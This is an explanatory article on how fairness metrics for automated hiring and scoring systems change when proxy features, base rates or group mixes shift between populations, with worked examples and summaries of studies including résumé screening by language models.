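# Fairness of automated scoring when proxy features shift between populations

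## What is a proxy feature, and how can it shift between populations?

Automated scoring systems give each person a score, a number that predicts something about them, such as how well an applicant will do in a job or whether a borrower will repay. Employers use these systems throughout recruitment. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) cites one count of more than 250 AI tools available for human resources, and an average of over 100 candidates per job posting. Anti-discrimination law forbids employers to reject people because of protected attributes, such as sex, race, age or disability, and developers usually leave these out of a system's inputs. Other inputs that carry some of the same information are called proxy features. For example, gaps in a CV are more common among women, and in a segregated city a postcode is a fairly good guide to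 race.

Proxy features can cause problems in the setting where a system was first used, but they cause more when the system is used in a new one. A feature that correlates with good performance at one employer may not do so at another employer, in another region, or five years later. A system that passed a fairness check in the old setting can therefore fail it in the new one, even if its code hasn't changed.

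### From past records to decisions

To build a scoring system, a developer collects records of people whose outcome is already known. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, describes the procedure with the case of a parole board. An actuary gathers facts about past parolees that the board could have known at the time of release, such as age and education, and adds whether a court convicted them again within five years. The facts known beforehand are the features, written X, and the later result is the outcome, written Y. A learning algorithm searches for a function of the features that reproduces the recorded outcomes with as few errors as possible. For a new person, whose outcome nobody knows yet, the function returns a score s(X), and a threshold t turns the score into a decision:

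Ŷ = 1 if s(X) ≥ t, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise.

In hiring, Ŷ = 1 might mean an invitation to interview. The threshold also affects fairness, because a model that treats two groups alike at one threshold can treat them unequally at another.

The algorithm gives weight to any feature that lowers the error, whatever the reason. Suppose men in a firm's records received better ratings than women. If the developer deletes sex from the inputs, the algorithm can recover much of the lost accuracy from other features that differ between men and women. Tschantz notes that, for this reason, few researchers favour this remedy, which computer scientists call blindness.

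Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much information about sex remains in a résumé after obvious clues are removed. Using 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, they paired each man's résumé with a woman's that showed the same degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his, to keep occupation from revealing the applicant's sex. Then they deleted names, email addresses, words such as "waitress", and hobbies, and trained models to predict sex from the remaining text. A simple model based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.75, and a language model reached 0.82. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly drawn man and woman in the right order; guessing gives 0.5.) Much of the signal is therefore in ordinary wording, where no single item looks like a proxy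 for sex.

Software can also create a proxy. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymized profiles from a German job-matching company and had language models write a résumé for each profile under 40 different names, varying only the name. After the researchers removed the names and neutralized gendered job titles, classifiers could still reliably tell the "male" résumés from the "female" ones by slight differences in the choice of formally neutral words. The difference between Turkish and German names left a much weaker trace. Such a proxy presumably depends on which writing tool applicants use, and could disappear with the tool's next version.

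### Two links, each able to change alone

The importance of a proxy feature Z depends on two associations. Its link with the protected attribute A determines how much it reveals about group membership, and its link with the outcome Y determines how much it helps to predict that outcome. Both links depend on the population. An environment is a population or setting, such as one employer, region or year, with its own joint distribution of features, protected attribute and outcome. The source is the environment whose data the developer used, and the target is the environment where the system is deployed. A proxy shift is a change in one or both links between the source and the target.

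Career breaks can be a proxy for sex. Fabris and colleagues report that periods without formal employment often lower a candidate's chances, and that this affects women more because they do more of the caregiving. In a region where fathers take long parental leave as often as mothers do, a break would reveal little about sex, though its bearing on job performance may be the same as anywhere else. The link with performance can also change while the link with sex stays the same. For example, two employers in one town might have the same applicants, but one uses software that changes every year, so a new hire returning from a long break needs months to catch up, while the work at the other has hardly changed in a decade. A break would be equally linked to sex at both firms, but its link with performance would differ.

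Postcodes are similar. Past discrimination has shaped where people live and where public transport runs, so a postcode is correlated with race and ethnicity. It also predicts commute length, which affects job satisfaction. If a company moves its warehouse from the north of a city to the south, people still live in the same places, so the relationship between Z and A doesn't change. But postcodes that used to predict long tenure may now predict early resignation.

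Official statistics show that the link between previous salary and sex varies widely. In the 2024 earnings survey by Germany's statistical office, Destatis, women under 25 earned as much per hour as men of that age, while women between 55 and 64 earned 25% less. Destatis' *Gender Pay Gap by enterprise characteristics in 2024 (unadjusted)* gives a gap of 19% in wholesale and retail and of −2%, in women's favour, in water supply and waste management. Yanatma (2026) reported an EU average of 11.1% for Euronews, but Destatis' *Europe Gender Pay Gap* shows a gap of 19% in Latvia in 2023 and 1% in Belgium, while women in Luxembourg earned more than men. These figures compare average pay without adjusting for occupation or qualifications, so they do not measure how well one person's salary predicts that person's sex. Still, salary would be closely tied to sex in a screen built on the records of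 shop managers in their fifties, and almost unrelated to it among school-leavers. The link between salary and the outcome being predicted also shifts. Some employers use salary data to predict whether a candidate will accept an offer, and in a slump people may accept pay that they would have refused in a boom.

### What makes a feature a proxy?

Tschantz distinguishes a feature's capacity, which is how accurately one could recreate the protected attribute from it, from its use, which is whether it influences the decision. Capacity is a matter of degree, and association can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could find a little capacity in a great many features. A combination of features can also have capacity. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are sets of features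 that together reveal the attribute.

It is disputed whether correlation with a protected attribute is enough to make a feature a proxy for it. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) discusses what relation between the two is required, a question the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson named the "hard proxy problem". One statistical answer, from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, counts a feature as a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the attribute. Hellman's example is a life insurer that may not use genetic data but does use membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership is a proxy under this definition because it predicts claims only through the disease. Many people would also call a postcode that a bank uses to predict repayment a proxy for race, but it doesn't meet the definition because postcodes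 also track wealth and income.

On Johnson's own account, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. This definition covers the postcode but probably not the Facebook group. The test in US constitutional law is intention. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that a hiring preference for veterans, 97.7% of whom were men, was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women. By that standard, machine learning would involve almost no proxies, since nobody selects features for that purpose.

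Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxy discrimination causally. They consider an intervention on the proxy, such as changing the name on an application without changing anything upstream of it. If the distribution of predictions stays the same whatever value the proxy is set to, there is no proxy discrimination through that feature.

Hellman finds the statistical, historical and intentional accounts all plausible as descriptions of how people use the word "proxy", and sees no way to choose between them on that basis. She argues that people want to know whether the law should treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the attribute. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why some attributes are protected, both of which are contested. In her own view, it depends on what a decision expresses. By that test,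 attendance at Wellesley, a women's college, is a proxy for sex, while the postcode is a less clear case.

The definition of a proxy matters when a scoring system is used on a new population. Johnson does not require a current correlation, so on her account a postcode can remain a proxy for race in a city where the two have become unrelated. On a statistical account, it is no longer a proxy there. Fairness metrics reflect only the associations among the people scored, so the statistical account is the relevant one for measurement, whichever account is right in law or ethics.

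Prince and Schwarcz's condition also has a mathematical consequence. If Z predicts Y only through A, then

P(Y = 1 | Z = z) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | A = a) · P(A = a | Z = z).

The right-hand side contains the link between Z and A. If Z predicts the outcome only through its link to the group, any change in that link also changes what Z predicts, as long as the groups differ in their outcomes. A feature with its own connection to the outcome can still predict it after losing its link to the group. For example, a career break that leaves someone behind on new software can remain predictive even when career breaks are no longer linked to sex.

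### Proxy labels

A proxy feature is an input, whereas a proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome the developer wants to predict. Tschantz's parole board cares about reoffending but has data only on reconviction, which misses offenders the police never caught and includes people who were wrongly convicted. In hiring, the desired outcome is usually good job performance, but Parasurama and Sedoc, like many developers, trained their screening model on whether an applicant had received a callback, which is a recruiter's decision. Amazon's abandoned screening tool, which they cite, also learned from past hiring and came to rate men's résumés higher. Data on employees can be flawed too, because managers' ratings can reflect stereotypes and tenure tends to be shorter for groups that face harassment at work.

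If recruiters marked down applicants for career breaks, a model trained on their decisions will find a strong link between breaks and callbacks, even if breaks have no bearing on the work. That link may hold at a second employer whose recruiters have the same habit, and a test against callbacks would make the system look stable and accurate.

### Four ways to compare groups

Demographic parity holds when each group has the same selection rate, that is, the same share of applicants selected. For any two groups a and b:

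P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

The impact ratio expresses the same comparison as a fraction. It divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group:

IR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) / max_b P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

In US practice, a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. When few people are selected, a gap that looks small as a difference is easier to see as a ratio. With selection rates of 2% and 1%, for example, the difference is only one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.5.

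Neither formula mentions the outcome. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, object that an employer could reach demographic parity by selecting members of the disadvantaged group at random. Equalized odds rules this out by comparing like with like. Among people who would do well, each group must have the same chance of selection (the true positive rate), and likewise among people who would not (the false positive rate):

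P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equal opportunity is the weaker demand that covers only y = 1. Predictive parity reverses the condition and asks whether selection means the same for each group, so that equal shares of those selected turn out well:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b).

An employer can check predictive parity on the people it hired, but to check equalized odds it also needs the outcomes of the people it turned away, which it normally doesn't observe. Both metrics are calculated from Y as recorded, so they are unreliable if Y is a biased proxy label.

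### Which shifts move which link

Researchers classify changes between source and target by the part of the joint distribution that differs. Two surveys, the one by Barrainkua and colleagues and *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), focus on fairness. The table shows how their categories apply to the two links of a proxy.

| Shift | What changes from source to target | Proxy and protected attribute | Proxy and outcome |
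|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The mix of features, P(X); the outcome for given features stays the same | May move | Holds for people alike in all other features |
| Label | The share of good outcomes, P(Y) | Moves only as a side effect | A given value goes with a higher or lower chance of a good outcome |
| Demographic | The size of each group, P(A) | A given value points to the group with more or less certainty | Moves if groups with equal features differ in outcome |
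| Dependence, or correlation | How outcomes differ between groups | Can stay as it was | Moves where the proxy predicts through the group |
| Concept | The outcome for given features | Can stay as it was | Can move directly |

Definitions of covariate shift differ in whether they condition on the protected attribute, A. The usual definition, as in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), requires P(Y | X) to stay fixed, while Barrainkua and colleagues require P(Y | X, A) to stay fixed. Suppose men and women with identical features differ in outcome, and the proxy's link with sex changes. Then P(Y | X) can change even though P(Y | X, A) stays constant. A system that doesn't take A as an input can only use P(Y | X), so a shift that counts as harmless covariate shift under the second definition is a concept shift for that system.

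A demographic shift can change how strongly a feature indicates group membership, even if the feature's distribution within each group stays the same, because it changes the group's share of the population. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on lending, shows this with Bayes' rule. If a feature value is 19 times as common inside a group as outside it, and the group makes up half the population, a person with that value has a 95% probability of belonging to the group. If the group makes up only 3% of the population, the probability falls to 37%, and the value would have to be about 614 times as common inside the group to bring it back to 95%.

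Dependence shift concerns only Y and A. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures it as a change in the Pearson correlation between outcome and group. If the overall share of good outcomes and the size of each group stay constant, this correlation is proportional to the gap in success rates, P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0). The measure is convenient because it needs no features, but it can therefore miss a proxy shift. Two employers may have the same proportion of women and the same success rate for each sex, while career breaks indicate sex at only one of them. The correlation between Y and A would then be equal at both.

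The plainest form of proxy shift is concept shift, where the same feature value comes to predict a different outcome. The 2024 survey calls it the hardest of the shifts that involve features and outcomes. Of the 26 methods in the survey's overview, only three address concept shift, alone or together with another type, while eleven address covariate shift alone. Most shifts in practice combine several types, according to Barrainkua and colleagues. A firm that takes its screening tool to a new country, for example, will probably encounter different group sizes, a different pay gap and different reasons for career breaks.

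## What happens to fairness metrics when a proxy's relation to the outcome changes?

Suppose an employer rejects every applicant who has had a career break and interviews everyone else. Among its applicants, 40% of women and 10% of men have had a break. A man and a woman are equally likely to do well in the job if both have had a break or neither has.

At the source, 60% of people without a break perform well, compared with 30% of those with one. The employer uses the same screen at a second site, the target, where 60% of both groups perform well, perhaps because the work there has hardly changed in years. Women and men apply in the same numbers and have breaks as often as at the source. Only the link between the break and the outcome has changed, which Barrainkua and colleagues would class as a concept shift.

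### One screen at two sites

If each site has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the screen passes 600 women and 900 men at each, so the impact ratio is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 at both sites.

In the source population, 360 of the 600 women without a break would perform well, as would 120 of the 400 women with one. The screen passes 360 of these 480 women, a true positive rate of 75%. Among men, 540 of the 900 without a break and 30 of the 100 with one would perform well, and the screen passes 540 of these 570, or 95%. In the target population, the number of people with a break who would perform well doubles, to 240 women and 60 men. The screen still passes 360 women and 540 men who would perform well, but there are now 600 such people in each group. The true positive rate falls to 60% for women and 90% for men, and the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 30.

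The table adds the other metrics, and a second target in which the link between the break and sex moves instead.

| Women / men | Source | Target 1: the break no longer predicts performance | Target 2: men have breaks as often as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% / 90% | 60% / 90% | 60% / 60% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| True positive rate | 75% / 95% | 60% / 90% | 75% / 75% |
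| False positive rate | 46% / 84% | 60% / 90% | 46% / 46% |
| Accuracy | 64% / 61% | 52% / 58% | 64% / 64% |
| Good performers among those selected | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% |

Accuracy is the share of people the screen classifies correctly, by passing those who would do well or rejecting those who would not. In the first target, it drops by 12 points for women and 3 for men. Each drop equals the share of the group with a break multiplied by the 30-point rise in those people's chance of doing well, so accuracy falls more for the group that has the proxy feature more often. The screen was slightly more accurate for women than for men at the source, but it is less accurate for women at the target.

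If accuracy is the aim, the screen was a sensible rule at the source despite reducing parity, because passing everyone would have been right for only 48% of women and 57% of men. At the first target, passing everyone would be right for 60% of each group, which is more accurate than the screen, and the impact ratio would be 1. Using the screen there therefore reduces both accuracy and parity.

An auditor who compares selection rates would not notice the change, because the ratio is 0.67 at both sites. That ratio is a warning sign, but if the employer had investigated it at the source and accepted it because breaks predicted performance there, the selection rates at the target would not show that this reason no longer held. Tracking the performance of the people hired would not reveal the change either. Among those selected, 60% of women and 60% of men do well at both sites, so predictive parity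 holds exactly before and after the shift. Everything that changed concerns the rejected applicants, and the employer never sees how they would have performed.

### Why the error rates differ at all

The true positive rates differ at the source even though sex adds no information beyond the break. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the general reason. Groups usually differ in how risk, here the chance of performing well, is distributed among their members. If a decision-maker applies one threshold to everyone, the error rates are averages over those different distributions, so they differ too. At the source, four in ten women have a 30% chance of doing well, compared with one in ten men. A gap in error rates therefore doesn't by itself show discrimination. A group may have a higher false positive rate because it faces a lower threshold, or only because it has a higher base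 rate, meaning that a larger share of its members have a good outcome.

That explanation applies at the source but not at the first target, where everyone has a 60% chance of doing well regardless of sex or career history. The two groups no longer differ in risk, but the gap remains because the screen still acts on the career break. Selection is now unrelated to outcome, so within each sex the true positive rate, false positive rate and selection rate are all equal, at 60% for women and 90% for men. These selection rates are the same as at the source, where the screen was informative.

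### When the link with the protected attribute moves

In the second target population, the break predicts performance just as it did at the source, but 40% of men have one too. The screen now passes 600 men instead of 900, which raises the impact ratio from 0.67 to 1. The true positive rate for men falls from 95% to 75%, the same as for women, and the gap in false positive rates also closes. These changes come entirely from 300 more men failing, though an auditor would record them as a great improvement. The same 600 women pass as before, and people with a given career history get the same decision as before.

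A demographic shift, in which only the number of women who apply changes, has less effect. If women make up 20% of applicants rather than 50%, their share among people with a break falls from 80% to 50%, but every figure in the table's source column stays the same because each describes one sex at a time. Fairness metrics depend on how common the proxy is within each group, P(Z | A), not on how well it identifies the group, P(A | Z).

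What does move is the overall selection rate, from 75% to 84%. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, show that this rate follows a straight line as the mix of groups changes. If r₀ and r₁ are the selection rates of the two groups and p is the second group's share of the population, the overall rate is

r₀ + p (r₁ − r₀).

If each group's selection rate stays fixed, the overall selection rate changes linearly with a group's share of the population, and the size of the slope is the demographic parity gap. In one example, a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other, so the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share grows from zero to 100%. Demographic parity therefore holds exactly when the overall rate doesn't depend on the mix. For an employer, a jump in the share of applicants who pass doesn't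 prove that any fairness metric has changed. The mix of applicants may have changed while the screen was unequal all along.

### Three conditions for carrying a result over

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which accuracy and fairness measured at the source also hold at the target. In the notation used here, V is the set of features a system uses, E is the environment, ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given".

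- The classification error carries over if Y ⊥ E | V. People with the same features must have the same chance of a good outcome in both environments.
- The demographic parity gap carries over if V ⊥ E | A. Each group must have the same distribution of features in both environments.
- The equalized odds gap carries over if V ⊥ E | Y, A. The distribution of features must be the same among the good performers of each group, and also among the poor performers of each group.

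Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) restate the same three conditions for medical models in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. The conditions are easy to check in the career-break example because V is just the break.

| Condition for | Target 1: the break no longer predicts performance | Target 2: men have breaks as often as women |
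|---|---|---|
| Classification error | Fails: with a break, the chance of doing well goes from 30% to 60% | Holds |
| Demographic parity gap | Holds | Fails: the share of men with a break goes from 10% to 40% |
| Equalized odds gap | Fails: among women who would do well, the share with a break goes from 25% to 40% | Fails: among men who would do well, the share with a break goes from 5% to 25% |

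The condition for classification error keeps the error rate constant among people with the same features, but the average over everyone can still change. In the second target the condition holds, yet accuracy for men rises from 61% to 64% because more of them have a break, and the screen is right about 70% of people with a break and 60% of people without one. Singh and colleagues correct for this by weighting each person in the source data by how common their features are at the target relative to the source. For men, the weight is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 for those with a break and 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3 for those without. At the source, 3% of all men were wrongly rejected and 36% wrongly passed, so the predicted error at the target is 4 × 3% + 2/3 × 36% = 36%, which matches the actual error. The calculation uses the features of people at the target but not their outcomes.

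The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a metric may still hold by chance when its condition fails, and we can't tell from the failure alone whether the metric will improve or worsen. In the first target, the gap in true positive rates grows from 20 points to 30, but the gap in false positive rates shrinks from 38 points to 30. An auditor who measures equalized odds by the larger gap would therefore report an improvement from 38 to 30, while one who adds the gaps would report a worsening from 57 to 60. Either single number can hide the change that matters most to qualified women, a 15-point drop in their chance of passing.

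Real shifts can break all three conditions at once. Schrouff and colleagues took a model that recognises skin conditions, trained on patients in two US states, and applied it to patients in Colombia. The two groups differed in age, in how common some skin conditions were among people of the same age and sex, and in how the images looked even for people with the same skin condition, age and sex. No guarantee about accuracy or either fairness gap carried over to the Colombian patients.

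### When only the base rates move

A shift can also change the proportions of good and poor performers while leaving the features of each as they were, unlike in the career-break example, where the meaning of a feature changed. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) analyse this case in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They assume that P(X | Y, A) is the same in both environments, while the base rate P(Y = 1 | A), written π below, can change by a different amount in each group. Their opening example is a hospital where a disease spreads in one group and not in another, but its symptoms stay the same. In hiring, something similar could happen if an employer advertised on a new website and drew many more unsuitable applicants of one sex. Suitable and unsuitable applicants would each look as they did before, but their proportions would differ.

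The assumption is the third of Singh's conditions, applied to all the features, so the equalized odds gap stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan prove this from the fact that a score is a function of the features. If the features of, say, women who would do well have the same distribution in both environments, so do their scores, and the same share of these women scores above any threshold. Each group's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) are therefore the same in both environments, so a screen that satisfies equalized odds at the source also satisfies it at the target.

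Selection rates behave differently. People who pass are either good performers who pass or poor performers who pass, so for each group

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | A = a) · P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) + P(Y = 0 | A = a) · P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a),

or, in short,

selection rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR.

Suppose a screen has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, and both base rates are 0.5. Each group's selection rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the impact ratio is 1. If one group's base rate drops to 0.3, its selection rate becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The impact ratio is now 0.76, below the 0.8 threshold, even though the screen's error rates for good and poor performers have not changed in either group and its accuracy is still 80% in both.

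Here the impact ratio crosses the warning line while the error rates stay the same, whereas in the career-break case the error rates changed a great deal and the impact ratio did not.

Predictive parity fails too. In the group whose base rate fell, the share of good performers among those selected drops from 80% to 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%. The odds that a selected person does well equal the group's base odds, π / (1 − π), multiplied by TPR / FPR. A screen that satisfies predictive parity at the source therefore still satisfies it at the target only if the base odds of both groups have changed by the same factor.

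### Parity under two sets of base rates

Asiaee and Aryan go on to show that, apart from special cases, no useful screen can satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of base rates. The proof needs only the formula for the selection rate, rearranged as FPR + π (TPR − FPR). Write Δ for TPR − FPR, which measures how well the screen separates good performers from poor ones. Parity between groups 0 and 1 at the source and at the target (marked with a prime) means

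FPR₀ + π₀Δ₀ = FPR₁ + π₁Δ₁,

FPR₀ + π₀′Δ₀ = FPR₁ + π₁′Δ₁.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

(π₀′ − π₀) Δ₀ = (π₁′ − π₁) Δ₁.

If at least one base rate has changed, there are two ways to satisfy this. The screen may be uninformative, with Δ = 0 in both groups, so that it passes good and poor performers equally often. Otherwise, the changes must be in exactly the right proportion:

(π₀′ − π₀) / (π₁′ − π₁) = Δ₁ / Δ₀.

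When only one group's base rate changes, the ratio is not useful, but the subtracted equation still applies and implies that parity can hold only if the screen is uninformative for that group.

If the screen is equally informative for both groups, the second exception requires both base rates to move by the same number of percentage points. Moving in the same proportion isn't enough. For example, a screen with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10 in one group, and 0.82 and 0.22 in the other, selects 34% of each group if their base rates are 40% and 20%. If both base rates halve, it selects 22% of the first group and 28% of the second, an impact ratio of 0.79. If the screen is twice as informative for one group, the base rate of the group for which it is less informative has to move twice as far, a ratio that changes in a labour market would not normally keep to.

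The theorem also implies that Singh's conditions for demographic parity and for equalized odds can't both hold once a group's base rate has changed, unless the features carry no information about the outcome in that group. An employer that expects base rates to change therefore can't have a general guarantee for both metrics.

### Tests on simulated and resampled data

Asiaee and Aryan checked the theory on artificial data with two groups and two normally distributed features, whose averages depended on outcome and group. They trained a classifier on source data with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 in the two groups, then varied the target base rates from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1. The equalized odds gap, which they define as the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates, stayed near 0.03 throughout. The demographic parity gap was close to zero when the two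 groups had equal base rates and rose above 0.2 at the largest shift, following the line the formula predicts.

They also resampled Adult, a US census dataset in which the task is to predict high income and the protected attribute is sex. With base rates of 20% and 25% in the two groups, an unadjusted classifier had a parity gap of 0.149, and with 8% and 45% the gap was 0.216. The first figure is larger than it would be if base rates were the only cause. If the error rates had been equal, a 5-point difference in base rates could have produced a gap of at most 0.05. The rest must come from unequal true or false positive rates, which would remain however close the base rates came. (The paper also offers an algorithm that resets each group's threshold to restore parity at the target.)

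Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models trained to meet fairness criteria (*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*). Their models convert each person's data into an internal representation and predict from that. One model learned to give both groups the same overall distribution of representations, which implies demographic parity. Another learned to match the groups separately among people with good outcomes and people with bad outcomes, which implies equalized odds. The researchers trained both models on data with equal base rates, then made the rates differ by removing up to 75% of the positive cases from one group. The first model's parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. The second model's equalized odds gap changed little, from 0.05 to 0.03, but its parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

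In all these experiments, the researchers built the shift so that only base rates changed. The results confirm that the algebra holds for trained models and finite samples, but they can't show how often a real change of employer or region takes this form.

Base rates do move unequally between groups in real records. Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, give an example from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants that records who reoffended. From defendants screened in 2013 to those screened in 2014, the share who reoffended rose from 0.327 to 0.636 among white defendants and from 0.486 to 0.706 among Black defendants. Such large increases in one year may partly reflect how the records were compiled, but a system trained on the 2013 data would still face them. Because the rates rose by 31 and 22 percentage points, no tool that was equally informative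 for both groups could have satisfied demographic parity in both years.

It's debatable whether a parity gap that opens in this way is a failure of the system. Biswas and Mukherjee prefer proportional equality, which requires the ratio of the groups' selection rates to match the ratio of their base rates, so selection rates should change when base rates do. This metric would also detect the first career-break shift, where the ratio of women's base rate to men's rises from 0.84 to 1 while the ratio of selection rates stays at 0.67. Like equalized odds, though, proportional equality needs the outcomes of rejected applicants and is unreliable if the recorded outcomes are biased.

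### Which relation is likely to hold?

The direction of causation partly determines whether to expect stable features within each outcome or stable outcomes for given features. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, study tasks in which the outcome and the protected attribute cause the features. In their example, pneumonia and the patient's sex both affect a chest X-ray. They assume that pneumonia appears in the image in much the same way for both sexes, and that sex and pneumonia are correlated only because of how the data came about. If the share of women among a hospital's pneumonia patients then changes, X-rays of women with pneumonia still look the same.

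In this setting, a model that satisfies equalized odds also has stable accuracy when the association between sex and pneumonia changes. Its average error is a weighted mean of the errors in four groups: women and men, with and without pneumonia. Under equalized odds, women and men with the same diagnosis have the same error, so changing the proportion of women within each diagnosis doesn't affect the average, as long as the overall share of patients with pneumonia stays constant. Demographic parity conflicts with stable accuracy, because the best predictor with stable error violates parity wherever sex and pneumonia are correlated. Makar and D'Amour also trained an ordinary neural network on X-rays selected so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Of the models they compared, it did best on test data with the same pattern, but it got rapidly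 worse as the association weakened and then reversed.

They warn that these results don't extend to tasks where the features cause the outcome, and that in some of those tasks a robust predictor can also satisfy parity. Hiring uses both kinds of feature, causes and effects. A skills test score is largely an effect of the skill that also makes someone good at the job, so good performers will plausibly get similar scores at the next employer. A career break comes before the performance it predicts, and any effect it has depends on the workplace. A screen that combines the two may satisfy neither assumption.

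An employer can't tell from base rates alone which case it is in. In the first career-break target, base rates also changed, rising from 48% to 60% for women and from 57% to 60% for men. An analyst who saw only those figures and assumed that nothing else had changed would conclude that the true positive rates were still 75% and 95%, and predict from the selection-rate formula that the impact ratio had risen to 0.70. In fact, the impact ratio hadn't changed and the gap in true positive rates had grown by half. Which fairness metric stays the same when the population changes depends on which relation changed.

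## How much do fairness metrics change between real populations?

Hiring studies can show that a fairness metric differs between settings but usually can't show why, because employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Medical and census records contain outcomes for nearly everyone, so researchers can use them to examine more closely which relationship between variables changed.

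### One vendor's models at 156 employers

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with short online games. The applications, submitted between December 2018 and December 2022, were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

The games measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a role, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees in that role from random people in its database. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and employers usually reject the rest without further review. The model therefore predicts similarity to current staff, which is a proxy label for good performance. Race is not an input, but game results can still be a proxy for it if racial groups tend to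 play differently.

Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, well above the warning line of 0.8, and the vendor's own researchers had earlier reported similar results. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, they found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of positions, meaning that the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. (The shares cover positions where at least 30 applicants reported their race, and they include a correction for testing many positions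 at once. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants is 17.6%.)

Pooling can hide such disparities because positions that favour a group offset those that disfavour it. Suppose two positions each receive 100 Black and 100 White applicants. One model recommends 40 Black and 60 White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67, and the other recommends 70 Black and 60 White applicants. Together they recommend 110 Black and 120 White applicants, a ratio of 0.92. Grouping positions by occupation also hides much of the problem. In computer and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, yet 16.7% of positions showed adverse impact. In sales, the ratio was 0.94, and 3.1% of positions showed adverse impact. New York City's official example for bias audits nevertheless appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

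These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove them from every model. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that training did constrain them to avoid adverse impact. A population shift could explain the disparities, because a model that treats groups alike among the people used to build and check it may not do so among the applicants for a particular job.

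Bommasani and colleagues can't test this explanation, because their dataset contains no job outcomes or other measure of applicants' quality. Pymetrics also used 555 different models, so the positions differed in more than their applicants. A position could have a low impact ratio because its applicants differ from those elsewhere, its model gives more weight to a game on which groups differ, or the constraint on that model was too weak. Game results might also predict performance better in some jobs than in others. The study shows that a fairness metric varies widely between positions, but it provides no evidence on whether the link between proxy and outcome varies too.

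### The same résumés with a different prompt

Some employers now screen applicants with general-purpose language models. They give the model a résumé and a prompt, which contains written instructions for the task and may also describe the company. Researchers can therefore use the same applicants and change only the setting in which the model judges them.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the names on real information technology résumés to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, then asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With a short prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero, as earlier studies had found. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.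 With Meta's details, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached 6 to 9 points.

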